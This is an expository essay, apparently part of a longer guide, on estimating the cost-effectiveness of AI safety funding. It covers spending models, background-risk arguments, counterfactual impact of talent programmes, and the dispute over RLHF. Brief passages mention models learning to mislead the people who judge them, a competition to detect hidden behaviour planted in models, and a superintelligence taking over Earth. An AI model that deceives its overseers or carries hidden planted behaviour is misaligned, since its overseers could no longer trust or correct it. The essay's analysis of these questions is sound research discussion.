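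In the model, a given amount of spending removes the same fraction of the risk at any baseline, so recommended spending keeps rising with the assumed risk. At a baseline of 95%, recommended spending is about 60% of GDP, assuming that enough money could still eliminate half the risk. If the danger at that level came from many unsolved problems at once, the money would reduce the risk by much less.

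The effectiveness of spending matters about as much as the risk. If unlimited money could eliminate only 20% of the danger instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 5.9%, and if it could eliminate only 10%, the best share is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random. When the baseline risk was between 0% and 2%, average spending was 8.1% of GDP and a third of the runs gave zero. When the upper limit was 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and only about an eighth gave zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". On average, the simulations support that judgment, but the result depends on the ranges he chose.

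Jones's baseline is also unusual in that it assumes no mitigation by anyone, including AI companies protecting their own products. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those researchers were already allowing for some safety work, using their 5% in the equation counts that work twice. The resulting share of GDP also covers all safety spending, including what companies and governments already spend.

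### Worth paying for, or the best buy?

A critic of Jones's paper noted that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in his model. Both numbers can be right, because averting a catastrophe can be worth more than a funder with a limited budget should pay for it, a distinction NunoSempere (2026) draws in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Similarly, someone might value good headphones at $6,000 but would be foolish to pay that much when an excellent pair costs under $500.

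A limited budget reverses the effect of the baseline. NunoSempere reasons that people trying to reduce existential risk should be glad to spend all their money to eliminate it. Dividing the money by the risk gives about $5.4 million per hundredth of a percentage point, and a funder should eagerly accept any offer at or below that price. If the risk were twice as high, the same money would have to cover twice as much risk, so the price would fall to $2.7 million. A higher baseline can justify a larger total budget, but while the budget is fixed, it can also justify a stricter standard for each grant.

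NunoSempere then estimates the cost of technical AI safety research. The inputs are the size of the field (300 to 10,000 people), its cost per person, how long people have worked in it so far, and how much it has lowered existential risk (possibly anywhere from 0.01% to 2%). The result is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduction. That range includes the $5.4 million threshold, so a funder can't tell from the estimate whether such research meets it.

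### When the work might do harm

NunoSempere included only the positive effects of safety research in that calculation, and acknowledged that the community's overall effect might be negative. People concerned about AI risk were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and publicity about the power of AI may have attracted less careful developers. The value of f in the chain could therefore be below zero.

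A 2023 tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities compares charities across causes. It measures work on existential risk by the proportional reduction in yearly risk, and gives AI projects a significant chance of raising the risk instead. According to a user's account of the default settings, a very large project against AI misalignment has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit would have been.

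With those settings, the expected effect is positive. For every point of risk the project would remove if it helped, it reduces risk by an average of 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.016 points. The sign would change if the harm were more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit, or if harm were as large as the benefit and more likely. The baseline risk can't change the sign in a proportional model, because raising it increases the harm and the benefit by the same factor. A funder who thinks the risk from AI is higher therefore has more reason to check whether a project might backfire.

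Even when the expected effect was positive, the tool's users had trouble telling that it was. Rethink Priorities ran 150,000 simulations at a time, and when the model allowed for a long future, the average switched between positive and negative from run to run. A few simulations in which humanity survives and spreads through space, or dies because of the project, outweighed all the others. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations. It also depended on the inputs being unrelated. If projects are more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would have expanded fastest, the expected value could become hugely negative. The user who described the defaults found that nearly all of the tool's risk-averse settings gave a negative result.

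In May 2026, Rethink Priorities used a successor to this model to launch a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including AI. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in the shares of total extinction risk assigned to AI, biology and nuclear weapons can shift significant portions of the money. The model also doesn't distinguish a project that becomes less likely to succeed as it grows from one that becomes more likely to backfire, though a cautious donor would treat the two very differently.

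### Should evaluators publish such estimates?

GiveWell publishes its calculations for global health, and donors have repeatedly asked for an equivalent in AI safety. Trazzi (2025) asked for one in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, and Michael Dickens answered that none existed. He said that estimators would have to invent highly uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree widely about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should produce more of these estimates.

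Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast. A research area can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that ran for longer than most of the AI safety field had existed. She also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the results.

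Other reasons relate more to incentives. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, pointed out that AI safety is a tight-knit field in which publishing criticism takes a thick skin. Large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses, since they can show them privately to their donors. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, confirmed that the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates.

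Donors without such access have to judge evaluators by their methods. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, says on its *Longview Philanthropy* page that it recommended a Longview fund for having solid processes for finding good grants and mostly following them. That is useful evidence of diligence, but a careful process can still use a baseline that the donor would reject. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, an attempt at public evaluation that took about 20 hours, classified organisations by strategy but did not confidently rank the six it picked out. It asked the large funders to share more of their reasoning.

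A more fundamental objection is that publishing a number makes a guess seem authoritative. Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that anyone who reaches a very high estimate from rough inputs should adjust it heavily towards what they would have expected beforehand, and that most people adjust too little. His advice applies especially to the career calculators, whose multimillion-dollar results depend on inputs nobody has measured. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* concedes that a single precise allocation can look more certain than it is.

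A funder that declines to calculate cost-effectiveness still relies on a baseline. Suppose it will pay at most $500 million per percentage point of risk removed, and it approves a $5 million grant that it expects to remove 0.1% of the risk. The grant is worth the money only if it removes at least 0.01 percentage points, so the funder has implicitly assumed a baseline of at least 10%. Rethink Priorities argues generally that explicit models make such assumptions visible, so that others can challenge them. For example, the baseline in the student's calculator was wrong by a factor of 33, and a forecaster could correct it because it was stated.

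Neel Nanda suggested a compromise in reply to Trazzi. An evaluator could estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions about AI, then do the same for other worldviews. Readers who disagree about the risk could each use the estimate that matches their own baseline, and the evaluator wouldn't have to settle the dispute.

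## How does the risk that remains afterwards change the value of averting a catastrophe?

The value of averting a catastrophe this century depends on how long civilisation would then last, and so on the background risk in every later century. In the cost-effectiveness chain, what is at stake is a fixed quantity, so the chain leaves out this dependence. An analyst also has to assume a path for later risk, and that assumption can change the estimate by a factor of hundreds.

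### Why a higher risk need not make safety work more valuable

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of civilisation has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. If an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr.

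Surviving secures the value of this century and a chance of each one after it, which adds up to

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v / r

The intervention is therefore worth

fr × v / r = fv

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is, because r cancels out. With v = 1, r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Surviving is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries, or ten years of civilisation. If the risk were 2%, the same proportional cut would remove only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be 0.1 centuries. Eliminating this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

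A cut of fixed size in risk is worth less in a more dangerous world. The cost-effectiveness chain leaves this out because it keeps the stakes fixed. If a risk recurs every century, making it ten times larger makes the expected future ten times shorter. Removing a tenth of a percentage point from one century's risk therefore adds an expected 50 years of civilisation if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a year if it is 20%.

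Even under more optimistic assumptions about the future, the 10% cut gains little if the risk is high. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the cut gains 0.5 centuries at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at 0.2%. If the intervention lowers the risk by 10% in every future century as well as this one, it gains about 0.56 centuries at a starting risk of 20%.

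Ten years of civilisation is a great deal by ordinary standards, since it gives 8 billion people 80 billion years of life. Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. He disputes the further claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, say, relieving poverty, because of all the generations it might save. His objection doesn't apply to Charles Jones's recommendations on spending, which count only people alive now.

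Background risk also leads to errors when analysts express an intervention's effect as a change in the chance of surviving for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises using cumulative risk in this way instead of the risk in each period. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries. Raising that chance by one percentage point through action in this century alone would require cutting this century's risk from 20% to about 12.5%. Over twenty centuries, a one-point gain would be impossible even if this century carried no risk.

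### If the danger passes

If the risk instead drops to 0.001 per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then gains 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. The intervention has the same effect on this century's risk in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the risk assumed for later centuries.

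The idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous stage and will be much safer afterwards is known as the "time of perils" hypothesis, a phrase that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad shows that the dangerous stage has to be short and the later risk very low for the hypothesis to make much difference. If the stage lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to q per century, the intervention is worth

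fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) / q

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous stage, which never exceeds fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. Its first row applies the same formula to a dangerous stage that ends with this century.

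| Length of dangerous stage | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averting a catastrophe loses most of its value if the dangerous period is long, because humanity probably won't survive to the end of it, whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

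### Will the risk fall?

People who believe in a time of perils usually blame the danger on new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise unless people learn to manage it. He examines three reasons to expect that they will.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who still has to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. On unity, he notes that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If they merged into one actor, it would care about at most twenty times as many people as each does now, so existential risk could matter at most twenty times as much to it. This calculation leaves out the effect of trust between countries, which might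 lead them to stop racing to build a dangerous technology even if none of them cared more about extinction than before.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that spends its resources well will move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a few centuries and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create risks of its own. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could direct one towards Earth, and Ord himself opposes developing it for now. Societies also don't spend their resources well on safety,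 because each country would rather let others pay to protect everyone.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, but they are probably millennia away, which is too late to keep the dangerous stage short.

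Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI safety, that AI could itself end the time of perils. Nick Bostrom, for instance, has discussed a future in which a single entity controls civilisation and manages the remaining risks. Thorstad says this argument raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. His objections to the other arguments therefore leave open whether averting an AI catastrophe would make later centuries safe. It might, if aligned AI systems then protected people from engineered viruses and nuclear war. But an AI powerful enough to do that could also cause an existential catastrophe if it had the wrong aims.

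The danger from AI might also come only once, when people build the first superintelligence, but that alone wouldn't make the future safe. Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI this century, which leaves about 7.4% from everything else. If the AI risk disappeared afterwards and the rest continued at that rate, surviving this century would be worth 13.5 centuries, compared with six if the total stayed at one in six. Each percentage point of AI risk removed would then be worth a little over twice as much, far less than the factor of 200. Rendall (2024) writes in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that mitigating one particular risk isn't enough because "we would have to reduce all of them".

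### A small chance of a long future

Many critics of Thorstad reply that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain from the same intervention is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2.1 centuries. That is 21 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay at 20%, and even a 0.5% chance of the drop would roughly double that gain. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that his conclusion holds only if the chance of ever getting the risk close to zero is itself close to zero, which would be very hard to justify.

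In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis is enough, on many assumptions, to restore astronomical value. For example, if the later risk were one in a billion per century, the 10% cut would gain 20 million centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance of such a future would still add 20 centuries to the expected gain. He called his approach "shedding zeroes", meaning that he reduces the estimate step by step instead of looking for one objection that would defeat it.

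Supporters of work on extinction may not need such tiny probabilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that we know too little to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. The essay adds that even a constant risk might be far below the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. Removing one percentage point of risk this century gains about 0.1 centuries if Stern is right about later risk, and a full century if that risk is ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect to gain about 0.55 centuries. Averaging the two risks first would give only 0.19, because this gives too little weight to the chance of a long future.

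The critics are right that uncertainty about later risk raises the expected value of survival, but it also makes the estimate depend on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. In the example with a 10% chance of safety, lowering that chance to 1% divides the gain by seven.

### Would the change have lasted, and would it have happened anyway?

A framework by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, separates the size of a change from how long it lasts and how much of it depends on a particular event. Let T be how long some state of affairs lasts if the event happens, and V the total value it contributes. ΔT and ΔV are the differences from what would have happened without the event. Then

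- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value of the extra time
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the duration that depends on the event

An event's impact, ΔV, is the product of its significance, persistence and contingency. Suppose a campaign wins an AI safety law that stays in force for 50 years, but parliament would otherwise have passed the same law five years later and repealed it on the same date. The law's persistence is 50 years and its contingency is 10%, so the campaign can take credit for five years of the law's benefits.

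Under this framework, the factor of 200 in Thorstad's example comes entirely from persistence. With a constant 20% risk, the intervention raises civilisation's expected duration from 4 to 4.1 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.1% after this century, the intervention raises it from 800 to 820 centuries. Contingency is 2.4% and significance is one unit of value per century in both cases.

The definition of contingency is partly a matter of convention. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a state of affairs would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without some event, it would exist only in the middle two periods; with the event, it exists in all four. The event therefore adds 1 + 8 = 9 units. The definition above gives a contingency of 50%, since half the duration depends on the event. They also offer a definition based on the share of the value that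 depends on the event, which gives 9/15, or 60%. Both definitions give the same impact as long as the analyst defines significance to match.

Multiplying average persistence by average contingency is a more serious mistake. Suppose a campaign promotes a safety norm that is equally likely to be a fad or an obviously good idea. A fad would last 10 years and would never have caught on without the campaign, while an obviously good idea would last 1,000 years and would have caught on just as early anyway. Average persistence is 505 years and average contingency is 50%, so multiplying them gives an expected contribution of about 250 years. The correct figure is five years, because the campaign has a 50% chance of adding 10 years. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the error by dividing the expected extra duration by the expected total duration, which here gives a contingency of about 1%.

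### Later events that cancel the change

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how the effect of preventing human extinction fades over time. A later catastrophe may destroy humanity anyway. If humanity isn't saved, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether the original intervention succeeded. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that the intervention still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt), so r acts as a discount rate on future benefits.

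Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work against extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. He counts only the benefits after those thousand years. If humanity stays on Earth at its present size, each year the difference lasts after that is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life. To match the health programmes, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average, so the rate of events that cancel it would have to be below about 0.000000012 a year.

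If humanity instead spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the rate only has to be below 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Thorstad's 20% risk per century is equivalent to about 0.0022 a year, far above both limits, though Tarsney's rate applies only after the next thousand years, when a time of perils might be over. Less pessimistic inputs raise the limit. If the $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and later civilisation on Earth supported 100 times as much value as today's, the limit would be 0.006 a year, which even a permanent 20% risk per century would satisfy.

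Tarsney also allows for uncertainty about the rate. He assumes only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen at most once per million years. With his other cautious assumptions unchanged, work against extinction is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. He is uneasy about this result because almost all the value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and many people doubt that we should base decisions on such small probabilities.

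He expects the effects of reforming institutions and values to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo reforms or achieve them later. A legislature can repeal an AI safety law, or pass one a decade after an earlier attempt failed. The long-run value of such a law therefore depends mostly on whether it prevents an irreversible catastrophe while it is in force.

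## Would someone else have done the work?

Replaceability can greatly reduce the impact of taking a job. Suppose a researcher takes a job at a safety organisation and does work worth 10 units a year. Had she declined, the runner-up would have done work worth 8, so the organisation gains only 2 by hiring her. If the runner-up then takes another safety job, worth 5, that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains 7 in total. If she gave up a safety job worth 6 that nobody else will fill, the field's gain falls to 1.

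Money is replaceable too. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a project worth 10 units, and there is a 70% chance that another funder would have paid for it. If that funder would instead spend the money on a project worth 6 units, the gift is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 units on average. If the other funder has nothing else worth supporting, the gift is worth 3 units. The donor therefore needs to know both how likely the other funder was to step in and what that funder's next-best grant would achieve.

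### Careers with and without a programme

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published cost-effectiveness models of programmes that draw people into AI safety research. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 50 forty-hour weeks of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, starting now. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

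Other work converts at fixed rates. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. A topic that the Center considers irrelevant to safety scores 0, and one it considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness scores 10. For each participant, the analyst adds up over 60 years

labour × researcher type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

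once for the career with the programme and once for the career without it. The difference is the benefit.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) starts with an invented case. A $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. With the programme they would study adversarial robustness, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years each. Without it they would be just as likely to become scientists but would study something irrelevant, which gives zero. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. If half the students would have taken up robustness research anyway, it would add 5.8 research years.

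For real programmes, the Center sometimes assumed that participants would have done much relevant work anyway. One example is the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. The Center guessed that half the researchers who entered were already working on this topic, which it gave a relevance score of 10, and that the rest worked on topics scoring 0.1. Their average score without the competition was therefore 5.05. The Center assumed that the competition would afterwards shift 2% of their research to its topic, raising the average to 5.15. The lasting benefit comes from this increase of 0.1, so an evaluator who credited the competition with all the relevant research its entrants later did would overstate the benefit about fiftyfold.

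| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day course with scholarships for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
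| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Comparison: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Comparison: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social scores about 6,000 times as high as Atlas, mostly because Atlas cost about 1,700 times as much. The social's estimated benefit was only three and a half times as large.

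The Center also discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, because people who join a field early can shape its growth. At that rate, a year of research that begins eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one that begins today. The adjustments for timing, productivity and leaving AI cut Atlas's score about 70-fold and the social's only about 14-fold, because Atlas's high-school students are many years from doing research. Someone who expects safety research to become more useful once better models exist would discount the students' work less, or not at all.

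The scores for relevance are even less certain. The Center acknowledged that its estimate of a programme's impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research matters. It had obtained most of its inputs second-hand, after "a short moment of thought", and Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss theirs. To find out what participants would have worked on without a programme, it asked practitioners for their impressions. It said this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records from before and after a programme with those of a control group.

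Commenters raised the same point. One calculated that the social's score implied about half a research year per attendee, which seemed a lot for one event. The Center's headcount was also a rough guess at how many people had stayed for more than five minutes. Even if the true effect were a hundredth as large, the social would still score 290, higher than Atlas, the summer course and the student group. But it would have added only 1.5 research years in total, and the Center didn't expect socials to scale well. Another commenter asked which inputs were the Center's own opinions and which came from evidence that the programmes had collected.

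The two comparison rows, which the Center calls "baseline" programmes, are other ways to spend the money, not counterfactual baselines. Each has its own counterfactual baseline, in which the scientist or student works on something irrelevant to safety. Several commenters couldn't see how one year's funding could produce 84 research years. The Center had assumed a scientist with ten times average ability working on a topic that scores 10, which gives 100 before discounts. If the scientist would have spent a fifth of the year on that topic anyway, the score would fall from 170 to about 135 per million dollars, just below the student group's 140.

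The formula covers only a programme's participants, so when a member of the student group takes a job that an equally good outsider would otherwise have taken, the group still gets credit for that member's whole career.

### What former participants can know

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, used a simpler method. In a May 2024 post, it reported what had happened to the 342 people it accepted for its 2022 course on AI alignment. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety. About two years later, 123 were doing so more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot concluded that these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although elsewhere in the post it claims this only for "most of the 20".

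The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in all. That is about £1,200 for each alumnus in the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

Counting only the 20 leaves out the other 85, who according to BlueDot found useful jobs sooner and did them better because of the course. BlueDot did not estimate the time saved. If it was six months each, the course added about 42 years of work through them, compared with 200 years through the 20 if they each stay for a decade.

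Using applications is a strength of BlueDot's estimate, because applicants wrote down their plans before the course could influence them. A plan is still only weak evidence of what someone would have done. Some of the 85 might never have found a job in AI safety on their own, which would make 20 too low. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and drew far more public attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have become interested without the course. BlueDot also made no offer to 108 of its 450 applicants that year, and their later careers would have been a useful, if imperfect, comparison.

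Most evaluations since then rely on what alumni say about themselves. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes in a field that had received at least $70 million. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for their survey. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, is one of the most open. In its survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field by another route.

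Former participants know some things that an evaluator can't easily find out, such as whether they had another offer or had even heard of AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS, and he is well placed to judge that. Jesse Hoogland, who founded another organisation, thought his research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Participants know much less about who else would have been hired for their job. Employers know more about that, but Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, that came close to addressing it. 80,000 Hours noted that in 15 of its placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

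Whether someone else would have filled a job depends on which kinds of people the field is short of. Weronika Żurek, whose review Thomas-Walters cites, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026, and found shortages mainly of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers. If that is right, a programme that helps one junior researcher get a job over others adds little to the field, though it may save the employer time finding a good candidate.

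### Using near misses as the baseline

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got into a programme with those who barely missed. Programmes already score their applicants, and people close to the cut-off probably differ very little. Suppose 60% of those just above it work full-time on safety 18 months later, and 45% of those just below. The programme then raised the chance of full-time safety work by 15 percentage points, a quarter of the effect you would infer from the placement rate alone. Statisticians call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require admitting people by lottery, and evaluators could find many of the outcomes on public career profiles.

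Many fellowships have cohorts of 12 to 60, which are too small to study alone, so several would have to pool their data. Competition for jobs can also make a comparison of fellows with near misses overstate a fellowship's effect. If two equally good candidates apply for one post and the fellowship's reputation wins it for the one who got in, the comparison shows a success rate of 100% against 0%, but the field has one researcher, as it would have had anyway. The comparison can also understate the effect. If the near misses join a different fellowship, it measures only how much better the first one is.

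Some people who run programmes doubt that the result would be useful. An evaluator from ML4Good, which runs short training courses, expected the three best participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison near the cut-off doesn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right. If a star researcher does work worth 100 units and had a 95% chance of doing it anyway, the programme adds 5 units. If an average researcher does work worth 4 units and had a 50% chance of doing it anyway, the programme adds 2.

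Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said that its main aim is to bring talented people into the field as fast as possible, even if many would have entered it eventually. He resisted the suggestion that MATS admit one cohort by lottery. His reasons were that he expects advanced AI within years, that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that the most important outcomes take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect admissions. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

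### When a result would have come later

Research results are often replaceable because other people are working towards them. The impact of finding one first then depends on the time gained, as with the safety law that parliament would have passed five years later anyway. If a method is worth v per year to the field, and someone else would have found it Δ years later, finding it early is worth about v × Δ.

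Finding a safety method early can reduce catastrophic risk if dangerous AI arrives in the time gained. Suppose a method would lower the risk from 20% to 15% if developers had it in time. Someone finds it a year sooner than it would otherwise appear, and there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI arrives during that year. The early discovery then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. It would lower the risk by the full five points only if nobody else would have found the method in time.

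The time gained can be zero if the result is useless without another result that nobody has yet. Getting the result earlier can also do harm if it helps people build dangerous AI sooner.

Both possibilities matter in the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs those people would rate highly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers had to get the basic method working before they could study its failures, such as models that learn to mislead the people judging them.

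Critics object that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that the more commercially important the method became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. Companies could also have trained models to imitate good examples written by people, which he thought worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

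Oliver Habryka thought the effect was much larger. He gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's recent success, which he estimated was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He also doubted that RLHF had been inevitable. He said that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other leading company to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano believed that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a better model, and that people would soon have noticed what such models could do.

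Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first appeared to. When Habryka explained that he put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that total. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought its release had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share also depends on how good a chatbot OpenAI could have made without RLHF.

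The evidence on that question was poor. OpenAI had released one version of its GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF and an earlier one trained to imitate highly rated outputs. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences, but the two versions may also have differed in their underlying training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. It had supposedly been built without RLHF, but that was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the model poorly.

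Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and argued that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Habryka's criticism was fairer. He recalled people who had said that their RLHF research was unlikely to happen without them, but denied that it would do much to speed up AI. Anyone who defends the work should assume it was equally replaceable when estimating its benefits and its harms, unless there is a specific reason for the two to differ.

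Small differences in how much sooner such work makes dangerous AI arrive can decide whether it was worth doing. Suppose a safety result arrives a year early but also brings dangerous AI forward by a week, and a hundred other safety projects of equal value each lose that week. The field gains 52 project-weeks and loses 100. If dangerous AI comes forward by only three days, the loss is about 43 project-weeks and the result is worth having. Christiano would probably estimate an even smaller loss, because he thinks slowing AI by holding back useful methods leads to faster and more abrupt progress later.

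### Safety scores that rise anyway

Ordinary commercial progress can also replace safety research. If larger and more capable models do better on a safety test without any special effort, a counterfactual baseline has to include that improvement. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the scores of dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both.

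Suppose a developer's new model scores 75 on a safety benchmark, up from 60, and models of similar capability usually score 72. The developer can then credit its new safety method with about 3 of the 15 points. The paper calls improvements beyond those from general progress "differential safety progress", and uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety gains.

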